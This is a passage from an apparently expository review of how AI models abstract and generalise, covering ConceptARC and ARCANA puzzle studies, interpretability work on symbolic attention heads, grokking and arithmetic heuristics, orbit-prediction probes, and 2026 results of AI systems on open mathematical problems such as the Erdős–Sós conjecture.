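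People saw pictures and the models saw digits, so the comparison is not quite fair to either side. Nobody has tested whether people working from rows of digits would also resort to arithmetic on the colour codes. The kind of output also affects scores. On puzzles that require removing stray cells and reproducing everything else, people scored 89 per cent and o3 scored 46.7. On counting puzzles, where the answer is usually a short row, people scored 61 per cent and o3 scored 80. o3's low score on the stray-cell puzzles recalls the trouble frontier models have copying long strings.

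### Seeing the puzzles as pictures

When the models received images instead of digits, their accuracy fell sharply. Without code, none of them got more than 6 per cent of the grids right at medium effort. With code, o3 got 29.2 per cent, mostly by using image-processing software to read the picture, while Claude got 6.9 per cent and Gemini 5.8 per cent.

The models' rules were considerably better than their grids. In the runs with code, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0 per cent of tasks, Gemini on 23.5 and Claude on 14.4. Gemini stated the intended rule about four times as often as it produced the right grid. Many of the failures were visual errors, in which the models misjudged the size of the grid, put shapes a cell or two out of place, or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in about half of o3's image answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's.

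The rules do not support either of the conclusions that accuracy alone would suggest, which are that o3 abstracts slightly better than people (from the text results) and that it can hardly abstract at all (from the image results).

### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

One objection is that an unintended rule should not count as an error if it fits every example, because the examples are all the solver has to go on. Beger and colleagues partly agree. They call such rules different from what the designers had in mind, but not incorrect.

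Their reply is that the rules generalise differently. In another ConceptARC puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured cells and has to return the middle one. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. A made-up version shows where the two rules part:

| Row | Intended rule: the middle cell | Unintended rule: the second-smallest number |
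|---|---|---|
| 2 5 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 4 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 3 9 (test) | 3 | 6 |

As in Marcus's copying problem, the learner has found the less natural of two rules. Claude still got the right grid in the real puzzle, by luck. The team found that o3's grid was right about 96 per cent of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55 per cent when it stated an unintended one. The figures are almost the same for Gemini, and for Claude they are 77 and 36 per cent. Some of the difference may arise because models state more unintended rules on harder puzzles.

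These figures cannot show which rule is better, because the designers' rule also determines which test grids count as right. But there is an independent reason to prefer the intended rule to rules like Claude's, which depend on the arbitrary numbers used to encode the picture rather than on the picture itself. If someone recoloured the first row so that it read 2 9 7, the middle cell would still be the answer, but it would no longer hold the second-smallest number.

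Other unintended rules are long. To cut one copy out of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure that deletes the background, finds the shortest repeating unit in each row and then does the same for the columns. The procedure works on the examples, but each extra step is another way it could fail on a new case. Some rules treated each example separately, which is close to using a lookup table instead of an abstraction.

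The objection is strongest where a rule is short and independent of the code. Claude was asked to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones. It chose the shape that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle, since the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. This rule would give the right answer on every test grid of that puzzle, but it would fail on a stack where the bottom shape was mostly visible. Whether that matters depends on what the solver is for. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar rules may be an advantage in science. But a person who tells a robot to take the bottom plate needs the robot to share their concept of "bottom".

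### New puzzles for old concepts

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (*ConceptARC at Scale*, 2026) wrote a program that makes new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. It combines a layout (such as a hollow rectangle with dots around it), a selector (the objects inside the rectangle) and an action (colour them green). They used it to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent whose rule was inconsistent or ambiguous.

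Of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63.5 per cent of the grids right, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.0 per cent. The models did well where the rule depended on position and badly where it required comparing or counting objects. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83 per cent on "centre" but 36 per cent on "same and different" and 33 per cent on "count".

On average, the eight models scored 54.4 per cent on the old puzzles and 31.2 per cent on the new ones. Practice on the old puzzles could explain the gap, but the new ones may also be harder. For instance, counting puzzles now require drawing the count as coloured stripes over the original grid. A human score on the new set would help to separate these explanations, but the study's main results do not include one.

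Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids on 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not apply rules consistently. If every grid had the same 63.5 per cent chance of being right, the model would have solved all ten on only about 1 per cent of puzzles, so it must have mastered some puzzles much better than others. On the rest, it may have found only part of the rule, or found the right rule and made slips in applying it. A solver that knew every rule but got 14 per cent of its grids wrong through slips would also solve all ten on about 23 per cent of puzzles. Sorting the rules the model states, as Beger and colleagues did, would show which explanation is correct.

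Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small transformer of 18 million parameters from scratch on the examples. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6 per cent of the grids right and solved all ten grids on 2 per cent of puzzles. With 24 examples, it got 77.4 per cent right and solved all ten on 58.3 per cent, more than any of the large models had managed with three. The architecture can evidently represent most of these rules, but the model lacked the ability to find them from three examples, which is the efficiency Chollet set out to measure.

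The team then examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. They recorded the numbers inside Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the third example, and calculated how often two puzzles with a shared label lay closer together than two with different labels. In symbols, this is the probability that

d(hᵢ, hⱼ) < d(hᵢ, hₖ),

where puzzles i and j share a label, k has a different one, h is the list of numbers for a puzzle and d is a measure of distance. Chance gives 50 per cent. At the layer where the grouping was clearest, the figure was 73.4 per cent for the action, 64.5 for the concept, 62.5 for the layout and 57.7 for the selector. Puzzles that involved moving objects, for example, tended to lie together even if one was about "inside" and another about "above".

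Visual similarity does not explain this. When the team compared only puzzles whose grids looked alike, the figure for actions fell by less than two points. The models thus seem to form an abstraction shared across puzzles, though it differs from the designers'. The low figure for selectors may matter more, because in half of the concepts the selector expresses the concept. If the rule is to colour the objects inside a shape green, for example, the concept "inside" determines which objects to change, and "colour them green" is only the action. But the evidence is correlational, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not alter the models' internal numbers to see whether the answers changed.

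### Analogies with the everyday world

The ARC puzzles deliberately avoid relying on knowledge of the world. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead presents 200 grid puzzles based on things people know, such as melting ice, candles, pulleys and cats. In one of them, teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. The ice melts only where hot water touches it, and the number of cells stays the same. Someone who sees the teal cells as ice can guess the rule at once, but to anyone else it looks like an arbitrary rearrangement of colours. Connecting coloured cells to melting ice is a bigger leap than the letter-string puzzles require, because both sides of their analogies are made of letters.

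Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, and at least six people attempted each puzzle. Chen and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 on the same puzzles. In the second column, answers with small slips that did not affect the rule count as correct.

| | Exactly right (%) | Right apart from slips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2 | 43.1 |
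| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

The gap is wider than it looks, because the models had twelve attempts at each puzzle and succeeded if any one of them was right. With text prompts alone, GPT-5.2 got 38.3 per cent exactly right. But Chen and colleagues left each model's reasoning effort at its default and did not let the models write code, so the scores are not the best these models could do. Claude's very low score, especially, may be partly due to its settings. One researcher also judged all the answers, which matters most for the column that counts answers with slips as correct.

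Recognising the analogy was correlated with solving the puzzle, in both people and models. On the pulley puzzles, Gemini recognised the pulleys every time and solved 67 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never recognised them and solved none. Among people the correlation was moderate (0.39), since someone can see what a puzzle depicts and still fill in a cell wrongly. Familiarity with the subject also matters. One puzzle depends on Kepler's second law, that the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and only one of the six students who tried it succeeded.

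## What trained networks represent inside

A general rule and a collection of narrow ones can give the same correct answers until a test includes a case where they differ, as with the two rules in Marcus's copying task. Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In different networks, they have found something close to variables, a complete algorithm, and a collection of partial rules.

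### Testing for cause

A network may contain information that it never uses, so reading its activations is not enough to show what causes its answers. Mondorf and colleagues found clusters of related puzzles inside Qwen3.5-27B, but the model may not use them. To test for cause, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the answer.

One method is activation patching. Suppose a model answers "3 + 4 =" with 7 and "5 + 4 =" with 9. A researcher saves the output of one component while the model processes "5 + 4 =", then inserts it while the model processes "3 + 4 =". If the answer changes to 9, that component carries whatever distinguishes the two problems. Another method is ablation, in which the researcher sets a component's output to zero or to an average value. If accuracy drops sharply, the model needed that component. Removing enough components breaks any network, so a good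 ablation study also removes an equal number of other components for comparison.

Much of this work concerns attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each attention step, each with its own way of selecting which positions to draw on. The best-known kind is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it a more likely prediction. But it can only repeat particular words, so it can't continue an abstract pattern such as "cup tree cup, road milk road, lamp fish". The next word should be "lamp", but there is no earlier "fish" to copy from.

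### From words to roles and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, completes abstract patterns. Each prompt gave two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and a third without its last word. Marcus had tested seven-month-olds on much the same patterns. The words were random and no word appeared in more than one example, so associations between words could not help. The model got 95 per cent right.

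According to Yang and colleagues, three kinds of attention head perform the task. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each example with the two before it. In "cup tree cup" the third word matches the first, so these heads attend to the first position. They mostly pass on the position of the match rather than the word itself, so their output represents a role, A, and is much the same for "cup tree cup" and "road milk road".

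In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" act at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the next word. They use the role of the last word in each complete example, which is A both times, to predict that role A comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" use the predicted role to retrieve "lamp", the word that fills it in the unfinished example.

To separate roles from words, the team used pairs of prompts like this one:

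| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer | Role of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup tree cup, road milk road, lamp fish … | ABA | lamp | A |
| tree cup cup, milk road road, fish lamp … | ABB | lamp | B |

The correct answer to both prompts is "lamp". If a head passes on the word, patching its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If it passes on the role, the model should now favour "fish", the word in role B in "lamp fish". Patching pushed the model towards "fish" in early layers at the third word of each example, where the symbol abstraction heads should act, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, where the symbolic induction heads should act. To find the retrieval heads, the team kept the rule fixed and swapped only the last two words, so that the two prompts had different answers. Patching then took effect in later layers.

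Ablation showed that the model relies on these heads. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero when the most important heads of any one kind were removed, but removing the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only after nearly all the heads in the model were gone. The symbolic induction heads also differ from ordinary induction heads, since a head's scores on the two behaviours are only weakly correlated (0.13).

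The roles are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head depended mainly on the role, but also to some extent on the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason about it, as it does with people. The patching experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they do not explain the 5 per cent of failures. The task also involves only one relation, sameness, which attention is well suited to detect because it measures similarity.

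### When roles emerge in training

Llama's ability might come from the design of transformers or from the data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tried to separate these two explanations by training small networks from scratch on a similar task. Each problem gave one complete example followed by an unfinished one. Most of the networks had the same design as the smallest GPT-2.

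The networks developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. They applied the rule by a different method, moving whichever of the two final words was correct into the part of their internal state that determines the output.

To measure how far a network relied on roles, Li and Webb averaged its internal state at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB. They then took new ABA prompts and changed the state h at that word to

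h − h̄(ABA) + h̄(ABB),

where h̄ is the average for each rule. They left the words alone. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer that ABB would require. If it is high, the network represents the rule in much the same way whatever the words are, and uses that representation to answer.

| What varied | Less variety | Flip rate (%) | More variety | Flip rate (%) |
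|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 200 | about 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Words in the vocabulary | 50 | 0 | 500 or more | close to 100 |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Words that can fill either role | none | about 0 | all | 98 |

Vocabulary size may matter because it affects how often each example repeats in training. With 50 words and two rules, only 4,900 different three-word examples are possible, so each occurs about 400 times in two million training prompts, and a network can learn separately which rule each one stands for. With 500 words, there are 499,000 possible examples, and each occurs about four times. The comparison between two and ten rules is harder to interpret because the ten rules were patterns of five words instead of three.

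When every word has only one possible role in training, a network can identify the rule from the third word without comparing it with any other. Networks trained this way on 100 words did almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts but failed when Li and Webb swapped the words' roles. Networks trained with larger vocabularies also passed the swapped test. More varied data made the networks more likely to learn the general rule, as it did in the experiments with COGS.

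With 50 words, longer training moved the standard network from a statistical solution to a symbolic one, a change that could not be seen in its accuracy on ordinary prompts. The network reached 95 per cent accuracy on new prompts while its flip rate was still zero, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller two-layer network took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it did. Li and Webb think it was too small to hold the statistical solution.

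They also removed features of the transformer that might help it represent roles. Flip rates stayed at 100 per cent when each position had its own weights in the small networks that follow attention, and when attention used the same numbers to match words and to carry their content. The rate fell to about 90 per cent when they replaced the similarity measure with a small learned network. Finally, they tried a plain network without attention, the kind that Marcus criticised. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to solve the task.

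Li and Webb conclude that the mechanism depends on varied data and needs no special architecture. But even their plain network had some helpful structure. It received each word as the same learned list of numbers in every position, and reused those lists to produce its output. Training on a word in one position therefore affected how the network handled it in others. Marcus's copying network had no such link between columns.

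The same pattern appeared in a task that involves matching people to their properties. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall". The flip rate for a similar intervention was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five and near 100 per cent with all larger vocabularies.

### Grokking

The late switch resembles grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training on the same data, starts to get new cases right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-understood example, a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After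 about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the missing pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. With k = 1, the number 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 50 is 50/113. Together they make one full turn and 37/113 of another, which leaves the hand at 37. The network doesn't add the angles directly. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them with school trigonometry:

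cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is correct. With only one value of k, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, which leaves little margin. The network adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the right answer.

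The team confirmed this by showing that removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved the network's performance. They also tracked the network during training. It first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the general method while the memorised answers still dominated its output. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. Without this or a similar penalty, grokking did not occur.

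The parallel with Li and Webb's networks is loose, because their networks already did well on new prompts before the switch, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network did not. Li and Webb also used no weight decay, though they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and can have a similar effect.

In modular addition, training can find an exact general rule from less than a third of the cases. But all the test cases were new pairs of familiar numbers, and the network cannot take the number 114 as input. The network's method is also specific to arithmetic that wraps around, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits for the same task.

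### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Pretrained language models do ordinary arithmetic in a much messier way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, mainly Llama3-8B, using problems such as "226 − 68 =". The model had to answer immediately, and the problems used only numbers it reads as single tokens, which for Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000.

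Patching showed that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt. The small networks in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. Only about 200 units in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, are needed for good performance. Most of them respond to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction result between 150 and 180 or an even first number. Each unit slightly raises the score of the answers that fit its pattern, and these increases add up to give the correct answer the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

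Several partial rules can together pick out one number. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 in that range end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2.

The team sorted 91 per cent of the important units into types by the pattern they respond to. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Other types still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not collapse. The model was much more likely to get a problem wrong when the team switched off units of several types that applied to it than when they switched off the same number of unrelated units.

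Problems the model got wrong had more matching units, on average, than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of relevant rules. But the units gave the correct answer slightly less support on those problems, and some failed to respond to cases that fitted their pattern. In Pythia-6.9B, which has published copies saved during training, the partial rules built up gradually from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. The team found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier method, or that the model switched to a general one late in training.

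Llama's method is more like the modular addition network's than the word "heuristics" suggests. Both add up several contributions, none of which would reliably settle the answer by itself. But the five waves in Nanda and colleagues' network follow one formula for every pair, whereas many of Llama's rules have gaps. A rule about results between 150 and 180 also can't help with a seven-digit sum, so a model that relies on such rules needs another method for longer numbers.

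Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed a structure that people do not easily recognise. Column addition also requires separate digits, which these models do not get when a number is a single token. Models that process numbers one digit at a time, or that write out their working, may use a different method.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

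Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and predicted them well. Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

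They designed an inductive-bias probe to find out what the network had learned, since how a learner extrapolates from a few examples depends on its assumptions. The researcher first specifies the state that should matter, which for orbits means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researcher then makes many small datasets, in each of which the output is a different function of that state alone, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each. If the network uses the state, its predictions should be similar for inputs with similar states and differ for inputs with different ones. The researcher compares the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly.

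With 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the transformer did poorly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. The team then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. One of the formulas that came back was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which distance plays no part. Five samples gave five different formulas, all wrong. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

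The network's predictions were bad, and Vafa and colleagues say that it behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But the samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, so it seems more likely that no simple formula fitted the predictions and the program found whatever formula happened to match each draw.

A more serious objection is that the network didn't need to learn about forces to predict its training data. The simulation ignored the pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and fitting ellipses was enough to predict it perfectly. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this objection with a simplified version of the experiment. Transformers given many past positions fitted ellipses, while those given only the last two learned a Newtonian rule. Two positions give a planet's velocity, which is enough to apply Newton's law but too little to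 fit an ellipse. The failure is therefore not inherent in transformers. But the result also supports Vafa and colleagues' main point, that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law.

The oracle also had the advantage of being given the masses. The force depends on a planet's mass, but a small planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the transformer could barely infer it from the positions. The team partly compensated by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, but it still gave a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

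It is also unclear how to interpret a low score on the probe. Vafa and colleagues applied it to transformers trained on moves in the board game Othello and on steps along a line with five positions. For these tasks the probe has two parts, each scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Task | Training before the probe | Same state, same prediction | Different states, different predictions |
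|---|---|---|---|
| Line | None | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line | Predicting moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | None | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Predicting moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On Othello, the trained network did no better on the probe than one that had not been trained on any games, and on one measure it did worse. But when the team fine-tuned both networks to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the trained network was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. The trained network had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. The probe may have missed this knowledge because it gives each board a random label, so a network that represents the board but tends to give similar boards similar labels would score lower.

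The team's explanation is that the network groups boards by which moves are legal. When they fine-tuned another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Predicting the next move requires only that set, so training did little to make the network track the rest of the board.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that they were forces. Masses are constant within one solar system, so a model using Newton's law would need to estimate only one number. Most predictions were poor. Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, so the difficulty was recognising where it applied.

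### How far this answers the case against variables

Llama3-70B developed something close to variables for ABA and ABB patterns without anyone building them in. The claim that neural networks cannot represent variables unless a designer supplies them is therefore false, at least for simple relations. The result does not settle the old argument over symbols. Yang and colleagues observe that it counts against the view that symbols must be innate, but supports the view that abstract thought needs symbols of some kind.

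A model with such a mechanism can still be unreliable. Llama failed on one in twenty of Yang and colleagues' problems, all of which a short program could solve. Its representations of roles also contain some information about the words that fill them, and other parts of the network influence the answer. Li and Webb found that a network can score almost perfectly on ordinary tests before it has any such mechanism, so high accuracy does not show that one is present.

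Much less is known about how many tasks depend on mechanisms like these. Nikankin and colleagues found their partial rules in Llama3-70B too, the model in which Yang and colleagues found roles. A single network can therefore treat one task abstractly and another piecemeal, so evidence from one task is a poor guide to the next. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of abilities that appear as models grow, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) propose that researchers look for a compact internal mechanism behind each ability and test it by intervention. Nobody has done this for most of the 137 such abilities listed in an earlier catalogue.

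## Unsolved problems and research work by frontier systems

Testing models on unsolved problems avoids part of the difficulty caused by secret training data. The data cannot contain the solutions, although they may contain every method the solutions use. In 2026, AI systems solved a number of such problems in mathematics.

### What an unsolved problem rules out

The problem has to be unsolved, which can be hard to establish. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

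A correct solution to an open problem may contain no important new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such solutions often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. An open problem is therefore mainly a test of new combinations, like "jump twice" in SCAN, but with far more parts and much longer chains of steps. It may also require a new idea, but experts can take a long time to decide whether a solution contains one.

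### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from the research institute Epoch AI, whose writers already know the answers. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the problems changed, but the set can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

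Epoch AI has since turned to open problems with FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site, looking for the most interesting and difficult. The system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Fixing the list in advance addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

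A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The team then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000. In the table, a graph is a set of points, some joined by links, and a colouring gives linked points different colours.

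| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours even if all its finite parts are as close as we like to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
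| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n numbers have, between them, many more than log n different prime factors? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every rational number a from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern that graphs with n points can avoid only up to about nᵃ links? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

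The repeated solutions are further evidence against memorisation. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the four proofs of problem 126, and three among the six disproofs of problem 74. A model recalling a stored proof would be unlikely to produce three different ones.

By 29 October 2026, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

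### How Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture

Problem 548 dates from 1962 and has a proof short enough to outline. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, if n is at least k. For k = 4 the limit is n links, so a graph with 10 points and 11 links must contain both a chain of four points and a point joined to three others. The limit cannot be lower, because three separate triangles have nine points and nine links but contain no tree with four points.

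Mathematicians already had an easy proof that twice as many links are enough, and they had proved the full conjecture in many special cases.

Astra's proof counts the same things in two ways. For each order v₁, v₂, …, vₙ of the graph's points, it counts the points linked to v₁, then adds up these counts over all orders. Each of the m links is counted once whenever either of its ends comes first, and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orders, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!.

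Now choose one point of the tree as its root. Call a linked point vⱼ a success if the points from v₁ to vⱼ contain a copy of the tree with its root at v₁. Let S be the number of successes over all orders. The proof shows by induction, building up from smaller trees, that

2m(n − 1)! ≤ S + (k − 2)·n!.

An order has at most k − 2 failures on average. If the tree is a root joined to k − 1 other points, only the first k − 2 points linked to v₁ can be failures, because the next one completes the tree. With other trees, some orders have more failures, but the average is still at most k − 2.

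If the graph contains no copy of the tree, S is 0. Dividing by (n − 1)! then gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so the graph has at most (k − 2)n/2 links. Any graph with more links must contain the tree.

Counting in two ways, averaging over orders and induction are standard tools in this field. The proof is new in its choice of what to count and in an inequality that holds at every step of the induction. It needed no new theory, yet specialists had missed it for more than sixty years. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that mathematicians have not yet properly digested the five solutions, so closer links to earlier work may still be found.

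### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each family corresponded to one solved problem, the success rate would be about 9 per cent. This estimate is rough because a family can contain several results, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well.

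OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others. About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a figure of about 42 per cent of the main results, citing OpenAI's own repository. The company has promised to keep adding formal proofs to the repository. Sutherland expects most of the results without formal proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

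The best-known result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to compute an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that this proof had passed a Lean check, but that people had so far understood hardly any of the proofs in the release. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

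The manuscripts also vary in significance. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his area of number theory and considered seven relevant, and that only one had a formal proof.

OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts or the model. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, therefore considers the claim unverified.

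A Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the written paper contains the same proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

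### How much was new

Several of the largest results extend work by people. The Navier–Stokes proof uses an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, part of the solution would have come from people in the days before the announcement.

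Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that describes three of the four fundamental forces, is a similar case. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory is mathematically consistent, which is half of another famous problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. He guesses that a solution to the other half, known as the mass gap, is "pretty far off", because there is no comparable work to build on. If AI systems solved the mass gap soon, it would be much harder to argue that they only complete programmes that people have begun.

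A committee of five physicists accepted the Yang–Mills result in November after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit (2026) rejects the claim that the result solves half the problem and sees in it few of the new ideas the subject needs.

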